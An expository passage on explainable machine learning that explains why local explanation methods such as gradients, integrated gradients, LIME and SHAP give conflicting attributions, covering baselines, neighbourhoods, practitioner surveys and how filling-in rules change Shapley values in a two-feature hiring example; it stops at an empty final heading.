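# Ambiguity in local explanations of machine-learning models, and whether added context resolves it

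## What a local explanation is and what it leaves unstated

A machine-learning model takes an input, such as the details of a loan application, and returns an output, such as a credit score. Training sets the model's internal numbers, but modern models have so many that reading them rarely shows why a particular application failed. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) build tools to explain these models. Some tools describe how a model works overall, while others produce local explanations, which explain why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Developers use local explanations to find errors, and people whom a model has turned down may want one to understand or challenge the decision.

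Different tools, or one tool with different settings, can give different and sometimes opposite explanations of the same prediction. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) note in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that the field has no consensus on what makes such an explanation correct. A common response is to add context, such as which other cases this one is being compared with. Whether that leaves a single explanation depends on why the explanations differed.

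A trained model can be treated as a function f that maps an input x = (x₁, …, x_d), with d features, to a number, such as a price or the probability of one class. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) writes a local explanation as E(f, x), a function of the model and one input. Other factors, such as the probability distribution of the data, may also affect the explanation, but the paper omits them from the notation for readability. This is safe in a mathematical paper, where the surrounding text states the distribution, but a refused applicant who receives only a list of numbers doesn't have that information.

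### The main methods

The most common kind of local explanation is a feature attribution, which assigns each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. The simplest is the gradient, the list of slopes ∂f/∂xᵢ at the input x. Each slope measures how fast the output changes as that feature rises slightly. A second method, gradient times input, multiplies each slope by the feature's value (xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ). *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) distinguishes gradients, which measure sensitivity, from gradient times input, which measures saliency, meaning how much the feature mattered for this prediction. If a feature's value is zero, gradient times input assigns it zero, even when the model is very sensitive to it.

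Both methods look at the slope in one place only, and the function may be flat there. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function of one variable that climbs from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although the output would have been 0 had x been 0. Their alternative, integrated gradients, requires the user to choose a baseline x′, a single input for comparison. The method averages the slope along the straight line from x′ to x and multiplies it by the distance travelled:

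IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The attributions then add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. For images, they suggest a black image as the baseline.

Shapley values come from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a way to divide a joint payoff among players. Here the features are the players. The method starts with none of the features known, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output moves when feature i joins. The Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders in which features can join:

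φᵢ = Σ_S w(S) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], with w(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The sum runs over every set S of features that excludes i, and w(S) is the probability that the features before i in a random order are exactly those in S. The value function v(S) is the output attributed to the model when only the features in S are known. Most models cannot run on a partial input, so v needs a rule for filling in the unknown features. A marginal rule draws them without regard to the known features, while a conditional rule draws them from cases that match the known features.

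Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the widely used version called SHAP. They proved that Shapley values are the only attributions of a certain additive form with three desirable properties. But the attributions are unique only for a given v, and the paper uses two versions of v. It defines SHAP values with conditional expectations, then offers a simplification that treats the features as independent, which amounts to marginal filling-in.

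LIME, introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), approximates a model f near an input x with a simpler model g, usually a linear one with few terms. It generates altered copies of x, runs f on each, and chooses the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how badly g imitates f and Ω penalises the complexity of g. Each copy z has weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is distance, so copies farther from x count for less. The width σ therefore sets the neighbourhood in which g has to imitate f. The coefficients of g serve as the attributions.

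Some methods explain a prediction with a set of features instead of a number for each feature. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) defines a sufficient reason as a set of features whose values keep the prediction the same whatever values the remaining features take. A sufficient reason is minimal if no feature can be dropped. *On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) includes minimality in the definition and gives the example of a classifier that admits college applicants who passed the entrance exam and have at least one of the following: an earlier application, high grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but has low grades. "Passed the exam and applied before" is a sufficient reason for his admission, and so is "passed the exam and has work experience".

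In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) loosen the guarantee to suit large models. An anchor is a rule that x satisfies, such as "the review contains the words *not* and *bad*". Among altered inputs that also satisfy the rule, at least a share τ must keep the original prediction. They set τ at 0.95. The share depends on how the method generates the altered inputs. For text, it replaces the words not named in the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words similar to the originals.

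Finally, a counterfactual explanation is a changed input for which the model gives a different output. In the example that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, use, an applicant with an income of £30,000 learns that £45,000 would have secured the loan. To find such an input x′ they minimise

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

where y′ is the output the applicant wants and d is a measure of distance between the two inputs. The search raises the weight λ until f(x′) comes close enough to y′.

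### One linear model, three answers

These methods can disagree even about a simple model. Take f = 2a + b, an input with a = 1 and b = 4, and a population whose average input is a = 0 and b = 5. The model outputs 6 for this input and 5 on average.

The gradient is (2, 1), the two coefficients. Gradient times input is (2, 4). The Shapley values with marginal filling-in are measured from the average output, 5. Learning that a = 1 raises the expected output by 2, and learning that b = 4 lowers it by 1, in either order. The Shapley values are therefore (2, −1). This agrees with Lundberg and Lee's formula for linear models with independent features, which multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value minus its average.

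| Method | a | b | Question that the numbers answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 2 | 1 | How much does the output rise per unit of each feature? |
| Gradient times input | 2 | 4 | How much does each feature add, starting from zero? |
| Shapley values, marginal filling-in | 2 | −1 | How does each feature move the output away from the average? |

Gradient times input implies that b raised the output, but the Shapley values imply that it did not. Both calculations are correct and exact. They differ because gradient times input compares b's value of 4 with zero, while the Shapley values compare it with the average, which is higher. The word "raised" doesn't specify which comparison to use.

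The sign of b's attribution flips here because of the baseline rather than the choice of method. Integrated gradients gives (2, 4) with a baseline of (0, 0) and (2, −1) with a baseline of (0, 5). Taimeskhanov and Garreau consider attributions that satisfy completeness, give zero to features with no effect on the model, and respect sums of models. They prove that on a linear model, every such attribution equals the gradient times (x − x′), where x′ is the baseline. For a given model and input, only the baseline can then change the sign of b's attribution.

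Two attribution methods can also rank the same features in opposite orders. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an investor who puts $100,000 into one investment and $1,000 into another. The model C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂ predicts the investor's capital after ten years. The gradient ranks the second investment higher, by about ten to one, while gradient times input credits the first with $105,000 and the second with $10,000. The investor needs the gradient to decide where to put the next dollar, but gradient times input to see how much of the capital came from each investment.

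For a nonlinear model, naming the baseline may not be enough to determine the attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), with input (1, 3) and baseline (0, 0). Integrated gradients credits the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller number all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values with the same baseline give each feature one half, because the output stays at 0 until both features have changed. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

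*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), concludes from such examples that when two methods rest on different mathematical choices, their disagreement reflects those choices and not the model. That seems slightly too strong. With a shared baseline, integrated gradients and Shapley values agree on any model whose features contribute separately, so a disagreement like the one over min(x₁, x₂) shows that the features interact.

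### What a request can leave open

A person who asks "why did the model give this output?" can leave at least six things unsaid.

- The comparison group is the input or set of inputs against which the explanation compares the case. Sarpong and Commey use f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients splits the credit evenly. With a baseline of (1, 0), all the credit goes to x₂, the only feature that changed.
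- The filling-in rule matters for any method that treats some features as unknown. *GRANITE* (2026) includes an example in which marginal and conditional filling-in disagree even about a feature that enters the model linearly, because that feature is correlated with another.
- The foil is the alternative output in "why this output rather than that one?" According to *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025), people often ask about a prediction because they expected a different one. LIME explains each class separately, so a user who wonders why the model chose "guitar" over "banjo" receives an account of "guitar" alone unless someone adds the foil.
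- The neighbourhood is the region around the input in which a method probes or approximates the model. For the function that climbs to 1 and then stays flat, a narrow neighbourhood around x = 2 gives a slope of zero, and one wide enough to reach below x = 1 gives a positive slope.
- The goal is what the recipient will use the explanation for. Wachter and colleagues distinguish understanding a decision, contesting it and changing the next one. Gilpin, Paley and colleagues (2022), in *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term*, describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. The developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, the passenger wants to hear that it was trying to save a life, and a court wants to establish who is responsible for the damage.
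- Background knowledge is what the recipient already knows about the model or the data. Günther and colleagues represent it as the set of functions that the recipient considers possible before seeing the explanation. Two people can receive identical numbers and be entitled to different conclusions, because one of them knows that the model is a small decision tree.

A new comparison group, filling-in rule, foil or neighbourhood can change an explanation's numbers directly. A goal changes them only indirectly, by giving a reason to prefer one method or setting over another. Background knowledge may leave the numbers unchanged but affect what a reader can infer from them. Sarpong and Commey's list of choices behind an attribution includes the value function, the reference, the path, the perturbation distribution and the rule for passing credit through a network. It covers the mathematics in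 more detail than the list above but does not include the recipient.

### Three situations that look alike

A request for an explanation is underspecified when it leaves open a choice that the answer depends on. The question about b in the linear model is an example. One way to recognise an underspecified question is to take an answer that fits one reading and check it against the other. As an account of how the case differs from the average, (2, 4) is wrong, because those numbers add up to 6 and the output exceeds the average by only 1. Once the person states the comparison, one of the conflicting answers can be ruled out.

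Greg's admission is different, because a precise question about it has several correct answers. Both of his sufficient reasons hold for the same classifier, applicant and definition. Darwiche and Hirth combine them into a "complete reason", which is that Greg passed the exam, and that he had applied before or had work experience. The complete reason is unique, but it is longer and could become hard to read when there are many sufficient reasons. *Anchors* instead picks the qualifying rule that covers the most inputs, so the user sees one rule, although the others are just as true. Günther and colleagues make a similar distinction between gradients and SHAP, which return one explanation, and anchors and counterfactuals, which may allow many.

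The line between these two situations is not always clear. Suppose the linear model approves anyone who scores at least 7. Our applicant, at 6, could raise a by one half or b by 1, and both are correct answers to "what change would lead to approval?" If the applicant asks for the smallest change to a single feature, the question becomes underspecified, because the answer depends on how change is measured. In raw units, the change to a is smaller. If each change is divided by the feature's typical spread, as Wachter and colleagues suggest, the change to b is smaller whenever b's spread is more than twice that of a.

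Answers can also differ because of sampling noise or retraining, even when the question is fully specified. LIME draws its altered copies of the input at random, so a second run can produce different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues, who introduced LIME in 2016, described it as fairly robust to this noise because distant copies receive little weight. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) argues that fitting a LIME explanation involves sources of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Runs that differ only through sampling noise estimate the same target, so more samples should bring their results closer together.

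Retraining changes what is being explained, because the new model is a new function f. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) reports that when models of different types make identical predictions, their explanations attribute the predictions to different features in more than a third of cases. It attributes this disagreement to the type of model and argues that more data or better tuning would not remove it. Adding a foil or a comparison group does not remove it either, because the explanations still describe different models. Specifying which model made the decision settles what that model did, but may not tell readers what they hoped to learn about loans in general.

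These situations can occur together, and readers cannot tell from two conflicting explanations alone which situation produced them. Repeating a run with the same model and identical settings is an easy first check, because any difference between the repeats must be noise.

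## Six explanation tools applied to the same predictions

Earlier work had found that methods such as LIME and integrated gradients rank features differently. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, studied what data scientists count as a disagreement, how often disagreements occur and how people resolve them. They began by interviewing 25 data scientists at three US companies in technology and finance. Of these, 22 almost always ran several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the results disagreed. One described a loan denial in which bankruptcy counted towards the denial in one explanation and against it in another.

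In the interviews, all but one practitioner said that the raw numbers are not comparable, because LIME returns the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up the predicted probability. They judged disagreement instead by which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these criteria into six measures. The table below applies them to two invented explanations of a credit score, using the top three features (k = 3). Explanation A gives income +5, debt −4, age +2 and job tenure +1. Explanation B gives debt −6, income −3, job tenure +2 and age +1. Features are ranked by absolute value.

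| Measure | Definition | Score for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Share of the top k features that both explanations have in common | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | Share in common and at the same rank | 0 |
| Sign agreement | Share in common and with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | Share in common, at the same rank and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical) | 0.6 |
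| Pairwise rank agreement | Share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order | 0.67 |

The same two explanations score anywhere from 0 to 0.67, so a statement that two methods "agree" means little without the measure.

### Results on tables, text and images

The six methods in the comparison were the gradient, gradient times input, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, LIME and KernelSHAP. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, and KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a weighted linear model. Krishna and colleagues used four datasets:

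- COMPAS has seven features for each of 4,937 criminal defendants, and the models predict whether a defendant's risk of reoffending is high or low.
- German Credit has 20 features for each of 1,000 loan applicants.
- AG News has 127,600 sentences from news articles, which the model sorts by topic.
- ImageNet has photographs in 1,000 categories.

The team trained a logistic regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted tree model and a neural network on each of the first two datasets. For the news, they used an LSTM, a neural network that reads text word by word, and for the images, they used the pre-trained network ResNet-18. They either ran the sampling-based methods until extra samples barely changed the result or used far more samples than earlier work recommends. Sampling noise therefore probably accounts for little of the disagreement.

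On the COMPAS neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for multiple defendants. For those defendants, features near the top of one method's ranking tended to be near the bottom of the other's. A pair could still have a positive correlation on average across all defendants.

Disagreement was stronger on the news text, where rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of tools. Rank agreement is a strict measure, since a word that moves from third place to fourth gets no credit. Krishna and colleagues found slightly less disagreement with more lenient versions.

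On images, the rank correlation was about 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP and 0.001 between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. The two figures are hard to compare, because LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each image and the gradient-based methods scored single pixels. Sarpong and Commey recommend checking that two methods explain the same output and use features of the same size before interpreting a disagreement between them.

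Explanation methods also partly agree on newer models. For emotion detection with a large language model, *PLEX* (2025) reports that its own method and LIME choose the same top word nearly 80% of the time but share only about half of the top three. The overlap then rises as the lists grow longer, partly because two lists that include every word in a sentence always match. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) compares a gradient-based method with attention rollout, which traces how information spreads through the layers of a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. With 72 input variables, the two methods share between two and five of their top six. Random rankings would share half a variable on average, so the methods agree more than they would by chance, but a user who acts on the top few variables could still act differently depending on the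 method.

*Position* (2026), a paper on models of DNA sequences, finds low agreement among five methods, including LIME and integrated gradients, in all three models it tests. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that models that generate text produce one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so an explanation of a whole answer has to combine many steps. Noise can build up across those steps, and scores can vary substantially between methods.

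### How practitioners choose between explanations

Krishna and colleagues then showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations from the COMPAS network and asked which they would rely on. About half worked in industry and half in academia, and 12 had also taken part in the interviews. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the times it was offered, and gradient times input only 7.0% of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned a method's reputation, such as its theory or how recently it appeared. Another third concerned whether the explanation matched their intuition. For 23% of the reasons, participants said that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data.

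Fourteen participants said they had met such disagreements in their own work. The paper reports that 86% of them used an ad hoc rule to resolve the disagreements or did not know how to resolve them. Seven followed personal preferences, five had no clear approach, and two used a measure such as fidelity, which is how closely an explanation matches the model. The sample is small, but the answers fit the reasons participants gave for their choices.

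Relying on intuition is risky when an explanation is meant to help find errors. If a model bases its predictions on race, an accurate explanation will look wrong to someone who expects prior convictions to matter most. One participant took an emphasis on age and race as a possible sign of bias in the data, but others favoured explanations that stressed the features they expected.

### Why the methods differ

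Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, prove that eight methods, including all six above, do a version of the same thing. Each fits a linear model g to f near the input x, as LIME does, by choosing the g that minimises

E[ℓ(f, g, x, ξ)], with ξ drawn from Z

Here ξ is a random disturbance applied to x, and the loss function ℓ measures g's error on the disturbed input. The distribution Z determines which disturbed inputs are likely, so it defines the neighbourhood. The methods differ in Z and in whether g must match f's outputs or f's slopes.

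| How the method disturbs the input | What g has to match | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adds random noise to each feature | Outputs | C-LIME, a version of LIME for continuous features |
| Adds random noise to each feature | Slopes | SmoothGrad; the gradient, as the noise shrinks to nothing |
| Multiplies the whole input by a random factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes | Integrated gradients with a zero baseline; gradient times input, as the factor approaches 1 |
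| Sets some features to zero | Outputs | LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which weight the patterns of missing features differently |

This grouping fits the pattern Krishna and colleagues found on tabular data. The gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and integrated gradients agreed strongly with gradient times input, but methods from different pairs did not agree well.

The methods disagree even about the earlier linear model, f = 2a + b at a = 1 and b = 4, whose slopes are the same everywhere, so neighbourhoods cannot be the whole reason. The methods that add noise return (2, 1), while those that scale the input or set features to zero return (2, 4). Han and colleagues trace this difference to the loss function. The methods that return (2, 4) evaluate f at the disturbed input but evaluate g at the disturbance itself, which is the scaling factor or the pattern of missing features. Each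 coefficient of g is then the slope multiplied by the input value. Evaluating both f and g at the disturbed input would make all eight methods return (2, 1). Some of the disagreement in practice is therefore a difference in units, which can be corrected by anyone who knows which methods multiply by the input.

The remaining disagreement is harder to remove. Han and colleagues prove what they call a "no free lunch" theorem. Let f be the model being explained, G the set of linear models, and d(f, G) the smallest worst-case error, over all inputs, that any model in G can achieve in approximating f. However accurate an explanation g from G is in one neighbourhood, its worst error in some other neighbourhood is at least d(f, G). This follows because g belongs to G, so its worst error over all inputs cannot be smaller than d(f, G). There is therefore an input where g is wrong by at least that much,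 and any neighbourhood containing that input will do.

The theorem means that nobody can identify a best explanation without specifying a neighbourhood. It gives less reason to distrust any particular explanation, because the input where g fails may be far from x or may describe an applicant who could not exist. If f is linear, d(f, G) is zero and the theorem rules nothing out.

### What the neighbourhood does to a step function

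Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, use a model with a sudden jump to show what a neighbourhood does:

f(x₁, x₂) = 2x₂² if x₁ > 0, and −x₂² otherwise

When x₂ = 2, the output is 8 for any positive x₁ and −4 for any other x₁. A user might expect x₁ to receive more credit near zero, where a tiny change could move the output by 12.

Shapley values with marginal filling-in do not behave this way. Suppose the two features are independent and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. If nothing is known, the expected output is 0.5. Learning that x₁ is positive raises it to 2, and so does learning that x₂ = 2. With both known, the output is 8. The contribution of x₁ is therefore 1.5 if it is added first and 6 if it is added second, which average to 3.75. The calculation uses only the sign of x₁, so x₁ receives 3.75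 whether it equals 0.01 or 2. The gradient for x₁ is zero in both cases, because the function is flat on either side of the jump.

LIME's attribution for x₁ is also constant on each side of the jump, even though LIME is meant to give local explanations. The version for tabular data weights each altered copy by how many features differ from the original, not by how much they differ. Changing x₁ from 2 to −3 therefore gives a copy the same weight as changing it from 2 to 1.9.

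Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose Neighbourhood SHAP, which fills in unknown features mostly from cases close to x. Suppose the neighbourhood is narrow enough to keep x₂ close to 2, and a share p of the replacement values for x₁ is positive. The average output in the neighbourhood is then about 8p − 4(1 − p). The output at x is 8, so the attribution for x₁ is about 12(1 − p). When x₁ is just above zero, p is about one half and the attribution is about 6. When x₁ = 2, nearly all the replacement values are positive and the attribution is almost zero.

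Changing the neighbourhood can also reverse an attribution's sign. Suppose a model with one feature gives a case a score of 6, and the average score is 5 across the population and 8 among similar cases. The feature's attribution is then +1 relative to the population and −2 relative to similar cases. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe this situation for an input whose output is lower than at any nearby point but higher than the overall average.

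### Fixing the neighbourhood

If the user specifies the neighbourhood, loss function and distance measure, the approximation usually has a single best solution. In practice, the width of the neighbourhood is hard to justify. As the neighbourhood in Neighbourhood SHAP widens, the results approach those of ordinary KernelSHAP, and as it narrows to nothing, every attribution approaches zero. Narrow neighbourhoods also give more variable results where data are sparse. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues suggest, as one option, a width at which the nearest 25% of cases carry no more than 75% of the weight. They also recommend plotting the attributions over a range of widths, which shows how much the width matters but not which width to use.

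A narrow neighbourhood can also mislead if g has the wrong shape for it. Ghalebikesabi and colleagues fitted a linear model to the step function near points where x₁ lies between −0.4 and 0. The linear model gave x₂ a positive attribution, although raising x₂ from 2 lowers the output there. Some nearby inputs lay across the jump, where the output rises steeply with x₂, and they had more influence on the fit than the others.

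*GRANITE* instead splits the input space into regions where the methods agree. For the step function, a split at x₁ = 0 would leave two regions in which x₁ has no effect, so methods that stay within a region would all give x₁ an attribution of zero. The influence of x₁ would then appear only in the boundary between the regions. Someone who saw only the attributions would wrongly conclude that x₁ didn't matter.

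### Training models so that explanations agree

In *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023) change the model instead of the explanation. They train neural networks both to predict accurately and to make the gradient and integrated gradients correlate. A weight λ sets how much the correlation counts relative to accuracy.

On a dataset of California house prices, pairwise rank agreement between the gradient and integrated gradients rose from 87% to 96% on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, neither of which was used in the training, rose from 56% to 79%. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points on a dataset about electricity, and the networks remained more accurate than linear models on all three datasets.

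Schwarzschild and colleagues also checked whether the methods had come to agree on meaningless explanations. They added random "junk" features to the data and counted how often at least one ranked in the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened 11.8% of the time with ordinary training and 9.1% with consensus training, whereas it would have happened more than 98% of the time with random rankings. So the explanations still separated useful features from useless ones, though the test is less informative about whether they rank the useful ones correctly.

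Consensus training also made the networks more nearly linear, as one would expect if the gradient at a point has to resemble the average gradient along a path. But linearity alone was not enough, because making networks more linear with weight decay, a standard technique, barely improved agreement between the explanations.

For a company building a new model, explanations that depend less on the choice of method may be worth a small loss of accuracy. Retraining does not help an applicant whom an existing model has already refused, because the retrained network is a different model. Schwarzschild and colleagues also did not test whether people make better judgements with the retrained models.

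### Is agreement evidence of correctness?

Agreement between two methods is weak evidence if both rely on the same choices and those choices could have caused an error. SmoothGrad usually agrees with the gradient because it is a smoothed version of it. In the step-function example, LIME and SHAP both give x₁ a constant attribution on each side of the jump, but a user interested in small changes would be wrong to treat this agreement as confirmation. Agreement between methods that use different neighbourhoods is more informative because it suggests that the result does not depend on the neighbourhood.

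Disagreement may be a somewhat better warning sign. Kamp, Bakker and Blok (2025), in *Explanation Bias is a Product*, trained two language models, BERT and the newer ModernBERT, on random sequences of 20 words or punctuation marks with random labels. There was nothing to learn, so an unbiased explanation method should pick each position as the most important about equally often. For ModernBERT on sequences of full stops and commas, the distance from this even spread, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.07 for LIME and 0.66 for the gradient, which strongly favoured the start of the sequence.

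In all six combinations of model and dataset, the method that differed most from the others also had the strongest position bias. In four of the six, it had the strongest bias towards particular words or punctuation marks. The reverse pattern was much less clear, so a method that agrees with the rest is not necessarily the least biased. The outlier changed with the task, so users cannot solve the problem by avoiding one method. When the models learned to detect statements about causes in real text, the outlier was integrated gradients for BERT and a version of SHAP for ModernBERT, at least for texts that contained such statements.

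Kamp and colleagues attribute much of this bias to the methods, because the methods give different results for the same model. That doesn't necessarily follow, because a network trained on random labels may still respond more strongly to its first input than to the rest. In that case, the gradient correctly identifies the first input, and the other methods are measuring something else.

A more direct approach is to test each explanation for faithfulness, or how accurately it describes the model. A common test is to alter the features that an explanation ranks as unimportant and check that the output barely changes. Han and colleagues ran this test in two ways on a network that predicts life expectancy. LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient times input did best when the features were replaced with zero. SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when random noise was added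 to the features. Each group did best under the kind of disturbance its own methods use, so the ranking depended largely on the choice of test.

Recent papers that introduce an explanation method for language models often report that it scores highest. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its method leads on every combination of model and task, while integrated gradients often receives low or negative scores. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of its methods beat established gradient-based ones in 10 of 12 settings, using a test that removes tokens from the input. These results may reflect real improvements, but they show only which method does best under the alterations used in each test.

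*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) argues that faithfulness is a form of accuracy, so one can assess it only against a specific claim about the model. Tests of faithfulness can differ in the claim they assume, the comparison points they use, or the way they combine results. The Shapley value of 3.75 for x₁ in the step function is accurate as a claim about how the case differs from the population. If a reader takes it to mean that a slightly smaller x₁ would have changed the output, it is accurate at x₁ = 0.01 but not at x₁ = 2.

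## A hiring model with two inputs: how missing inputs are filled in

Shapley values depend on the filling-in rule, which supplies values for the features treated as unknown. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) shows how much this choice matters, using the example of a moving company that screens job applicants with a model.

The company records two yes-or-no features, "is male" and "is a good lifter". Merrick and Taly compare two models. One recommends every man, and the other recommends only men who are good lifters. An output of 1 means "hire".

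| Male | Good lifter | Share of applicants | Sex-only model | Model that needs both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

In this invented population, 90% of applicants are men, 50% are good lifters, and every good lifter is a man. The task is to explain why each model recommends a man who is a good lifter, written (1, 1).

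### Four ways to fill in a missing feature

Let v(male) be the average output when only the applicant's sex is known, and define v(lifter), v(none) and v(both) in the same way. Two features can join in only two orders, so the Shapley values are

φ_male = ½ [v(male) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(lifter)]

φ_lifter = ½ [v(lifter) − v(none)] + ½ [v(both) − v(male)]

When both features are known, nothing needs filling in, so v(both) is 1 for both models. The other three values depend on the rule. Here the conditional rule draws from applicants who match the known features, and the marginal rule draws from all applicants. Merrick and Taly consider two other rules. The product-of-marginals rule draws each unknown feature separately, which also breaks any correlation among the unknown features. The uniform rule gives every possible value the same chance, so half of the imagined applicants are women.

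For the sex-only model under the conditional rule, v(none) is 0.9, the share of men. Learning only that the applicant is male raises the average output to 1, and so does learning only that the applicant is a good lifter, because every good lifter is a man. Each feature therefore adds 0.1 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.05. Sex and lifting ability get the same credit, although the model never uses lifting ability.

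Under the marginal rule, learning that the applicant is a good lifter leaves the average at 0.9, because the rule still draws his sex from all applicants. Whichever input is revealed first, sex adds 0.1 and lifting ability adds nothing, so the attributions are (0.10, 0).

| Model | Rule | v(none) | v(male) | v(lifter) | φ_male | φ_lifter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | Conditional | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
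| Sex only | Marginal | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sex only | Product of marginals | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Sex only | Uniform | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Needs both | Conditional | 0.5 | 0.556 | 1 | 0.028 | 0.472 |
| Needs both | Marginal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Needs both | Product of marginals | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Needs both | Uniform | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

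For the model that needs both features, the conditional v(male) is 0.5/0.9 = 0.556, which is the share of men who are good lifters. The product rule starts from 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 because it treats sex and lifting ability as independent.

Merrick and Taly find it odd that three of the four rules give lifting ability far more credit than sex in this second model, which treats the two features alike. Lifting ability gets more credit because good lifters are rarer than men. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, defend this kind of result, arguing that a value farther from its average should get more credit for moving the output away from the average.

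The uniform rule avoids the asymmetry by ignoring how common each value is, but this can cause worse problems on real data. Merrick and Taly tried the rule on a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Nearly all the attribution went to capital gains, although this person, like more than 90% of the people in the dataset, had none. Uniform draws almost never produce a capital gain of zero, so the rule compared this person almost entirely with hypothetical people who had capital gains, which are rare in the dataset.

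### The argument for marginal filling-in

Merrick and Taly consider (0.05, 0.05) misleading for anyone checking the sex-only model for discrimination, because it suggests that the model relies equally on sex and lifting ability. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) point out the opposite risk, that the conditional rule can give a large attribution to a sensitive feature deliberately left out of a model. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule also gave non-zero attributions to the other seven.

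Janzing and colleagues give a causal argument for the marginal rule. They distinguish a person's real features from the entries that a program receives. If someone types a different entry for sex, the entry for lifting ability stays as it was, however strongly the two are correlated among real applicants. Causal theory writes such an intervention as do(X = x), in contrast to merely observing that X = x. For a set S of entries fixed by hand, the expected output is

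E[output | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

where X_rest follows its usual distribution, regardless of x_S. This is the marginal value function, which is why many papers call the marginal rule "interventional" and the conditional rule "observational". The argument needs only one piece of causal knowledge, that the entries determine the output.

The same paper tests both rules on linear models, some fitted to smartphone motion data. It measures each rule's error against αⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]), the coefficient times the feature's difference from its average, and finds the marginal rule more accurate. But this target is the marginal Shapley value of a linear model, so the test measures how far the conditional values are from the marginal ones and gives no independent reason to prefer either.

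Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, objects that the conditional rule treats correlation as causation. With two features, the conditional values average the results of two causal assumptions, that the first feature influences the second and that the second influences the first. At most one of these is likely to be true. In the sex-only model, putting sex first gives (0.10, 0) and putting lifting ability first gives (0, 0.10), which average to (0.05, 0.05).

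This objection is strong if readers interpret the attributions as causal effects, but they can also interpret them as measures of how informative each feature is about the prediction. Someone who learns only that an applicant is a good lifter can be certain that the sex-only model will recommend him, and the credit given to lifting ability measures that gain in certainty. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends the conditional rule on these grounds for questions about which features carry information about the prediction in the population that produced the data.

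### Applicants who do not exist

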